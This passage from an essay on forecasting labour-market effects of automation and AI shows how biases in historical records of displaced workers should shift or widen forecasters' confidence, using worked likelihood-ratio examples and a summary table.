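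But workers often protest before they know how a change will turn out, and a minority who lose badly can leave many documents. English bootmakers struck against the sewing machine for more than a year, yet Vipond found that it rarely displaced men already in the trade. If 40% of smooth transitions leave a harsh record, the ratio rises to 40/60, or two thirds. Five independent records then leave confidence at 12%. If all five come from the minutes of one parliamentary committee, they count as one record, and confidence is 40%.

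Correcting for biases in the historical records makes a pessimist more confident of smooth adjustment and an optimist less confident. If a forecaster has one record biased in each direction, the ratios of 1.5 and two thirds multiply to 1, and the forecaster returns to even odds.

### Moving the estimate or widening the range

A forecaster who knows which way a gap biases the record should adjust their best estimate, but if the direction is unknown, they should only widen the range around that estimate.

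Suppose a historian finds records for 70% of a group of displaced workers, and those workers lost 10% of their income on average. Burial and poor relief records suggest that the missing 30% lost between 20% and 40%. The true average loss for the whole group is then between 13% and 19%, so the best estimate moves from 10% to about 16%.

If the historian has no such records, the missing workers might have done better or worse than the others. Allowing for a difference of 20 percentage points either way gives a true loss of between 4% and 16%. The best estimate is still 10%, but it is much less certain. (The worst-case bounds used for linked censuses take this to the extreme.)

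A wider forecast range can matter a lot even when the best estimate stays the same. If forecast errors follow a bell curve around a 10% loss with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true loss has about a 2% chance of exceeding 16%. Doubling the standard deviation to 6 points raises that chance to about 16%. A government designing wage insurance needs to plan for losses that large.

When economists assumed rapid AI progress, their median forecast for participation in 2050 dropped from 58.3% to 55.0%, and the range of their forecasts widened. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts for the rapid scenario, the 10th to 90th percentile range was about 45% to 65%. Most of the extra width came from disagreement among the economists, who were individually hardly less sure of their forecasts. A typical economist's own range was about 15 points wide with or without rapid progress, but the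 middle half of the economists' best guesses spanned 10 points in the rapid scenario, up from 5.

Uncertainty about the quality of the records also lowers confidence in a yes-or-no claim, even without proof that the records are biased. In the earlier example of five independent reassuring records, the forecaster might think it equally likely that 20% or 40% of rough transitions leave a reassuring record. The chance of seeing all five after a rough transition is then the average of 0.2⁵ and 0.4⁵, or about 0.5%. After a smooth one it is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The likelihood ratio is about 15, which gives 94% confidence instead of 99.6%.

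### Missing evidence is not evidence of harm

Forecasters should not assume that displaced workers suffered just because their records are missing. Under the updating rule, finding that reassuring records are weaker evidence lowers confidence that workers will fare well towards the starting odds, but never below them. To go lower, a forecaster needs evidence of harm, such as Cockriel's finding that American shoemakers lost property where competition from machines was strongest.

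A lack of petitions is stronger evidence of a smooth transition when the workers could easily have petitioned. Suppose that organised workers send petitions after 80% of rough transitions and 30% of smooth ones. If a trade of organised workers sent none, the likelihood ratio is 70/20, or 3.5, in favour of a smooth transition, and a forecaster who started at even odds should be 78% confident of one. Scattered home workers, such as the women who spun in Suffolk cottages, might petition after only 20% of rough transitions and 10% of smooth ones. A lack of petitions from them has a ratio of 90/80, which should raise the same forecaster's confidence only to 53%.

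A lack of reported job losses is stronger evidence today than it was in the past, because researchers now have good records and are looking hard for losses. Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped expecting a "jobs apocalypse" in 2026, after the entry-level white-collar losses he had expected did not appear. He was right to become less worried about sudden mass job loss. But payroll data on young workers in jobs exposed to AI are a reason not to assume that the entry-level market is unaffected, and four years without visible losses would be weak evidence against a slow decline.

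Missing people can be evidence of harm only when displacement itself makes them more likely to disappear from the records. Suppose 70% of displaced workers are missing from the next census, compared with 50% of similar workers in other trades. The difference might be due to early death or to emigration for better jobs, so a historian has to find out which before concluding that the workers suffered.

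### The biases may cancel

Some gaps in the records make the past look better than it was, and others make it look worse. These biases cancel only if they are about equally large and affect the same claim. The falling heights of soldiers probably make industrialisation look too harmful to later cohorts, but that can't offset the bias from incumbents disappearing from a wage series.

Biases that cancel still add uncertainty. Suppose one gap makes income losses look 10 points too small and another makes them look 10 points too large, and the estimate of each error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best estimate of income losses stays the same, but if the two errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points.

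The errors in the historical record are most likely to cancel out for the claim that later cohorts did as well as earlier ones. The popular version of Engels' pause exaggerates how long wages lagged, while historians' neglect of women's lost work hides some of the damage. For incumbents, more of the gaps hide harm. The main exception is the omission of successful emigrants, which makes incumbents' outcomes look worse than they were, but few of the records show how many such emigrants there were.

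### Discounting history leaves the prior to decide

A forecaster's confidence before seeing a piece of evidence is called a prior, and the weaker the evidence, the more their final confidence depends on that prior. With a combined likelihood ratio of 243, a forecaster who starts at 20% ends at 98%, and one who starts at 80% ends at 99.9%. With a ratio of 1.5, they end at 27% and 86%, so they still disagree almost as much as before, even though they have seen the same record.

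That result is uncomfortable, but treating biased records as reliable would only hide it. Experts on AI already disagree in much this way. Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differed mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

A forecaster can, however, base a prior on evidence. For incumbents, the starting point could be modern studies of mass layoffs, which found large losses, or the Swedish study of declining occupations, which found small ones. How fast the technology spreads can help the forecaster choose between them. If the choice of prior still changes the answer, the forecaster should publish results for several priors so that readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the evidence.

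### How far to move on each version

Two hypothetical forecasters can show the rough size of these corrections. Both started at even odds. One read the familiar reassuring history of bank tellers, growing job totals and rising average wages, and moved to 80% confidence in each of the four versions of the claim, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of 4. The other read about the Luddites, the ruined weavers and Engels' pause, and moved to 20%, a ratio of one quarter. The table shows where each should end up after allowing for the gaps in the record. Its figures are judgements, and any of them could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

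The reassured forecaster should lower their confidence most about incumbent workers, from 80% to about 50%, because job totals and average wages are weak evidence about them. The pessimist should revise their forecast of total employment most, because the weavers' misery is hardly evidence about the number of jobs in Britain. Both should also widen any numerical range they give for household and town recovery, since few records cover wives' earnings or local decline.

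These corrections apply only to the historical record. A forecaster who thinks AI will spread faster or affect more kinds of work than earlier machines has to adjust for that separately.

| Version of the claim | Gaps that matter most | Reassured forecaster, starting from 80% | Pessimistic forecaster, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment recovers | Uncounted spinners, growing population | Down slightly, to about 75% | Up a lot, to about 45% |
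| Later cohorts do as well | Women's lost work and excluded entrants flatter the past; the exaggerated pause and soldiers' heights blacken it | Down somewhat, to about 70% | Up a good deal, to about 40% |
| Displaced incumbents recover | Averages that omit them, early deaths, failed links, long horizons; protest records and lost emigrants work the other way | Down a lot, to about 50% | Up somewhat, to about 30% |
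| Households and towns recover | Wives' earnings, casual work, parishes that sent no reply | Down a good deal, to about 60%, with a wider range | Up somewhat, to about 30%, with a wider range |
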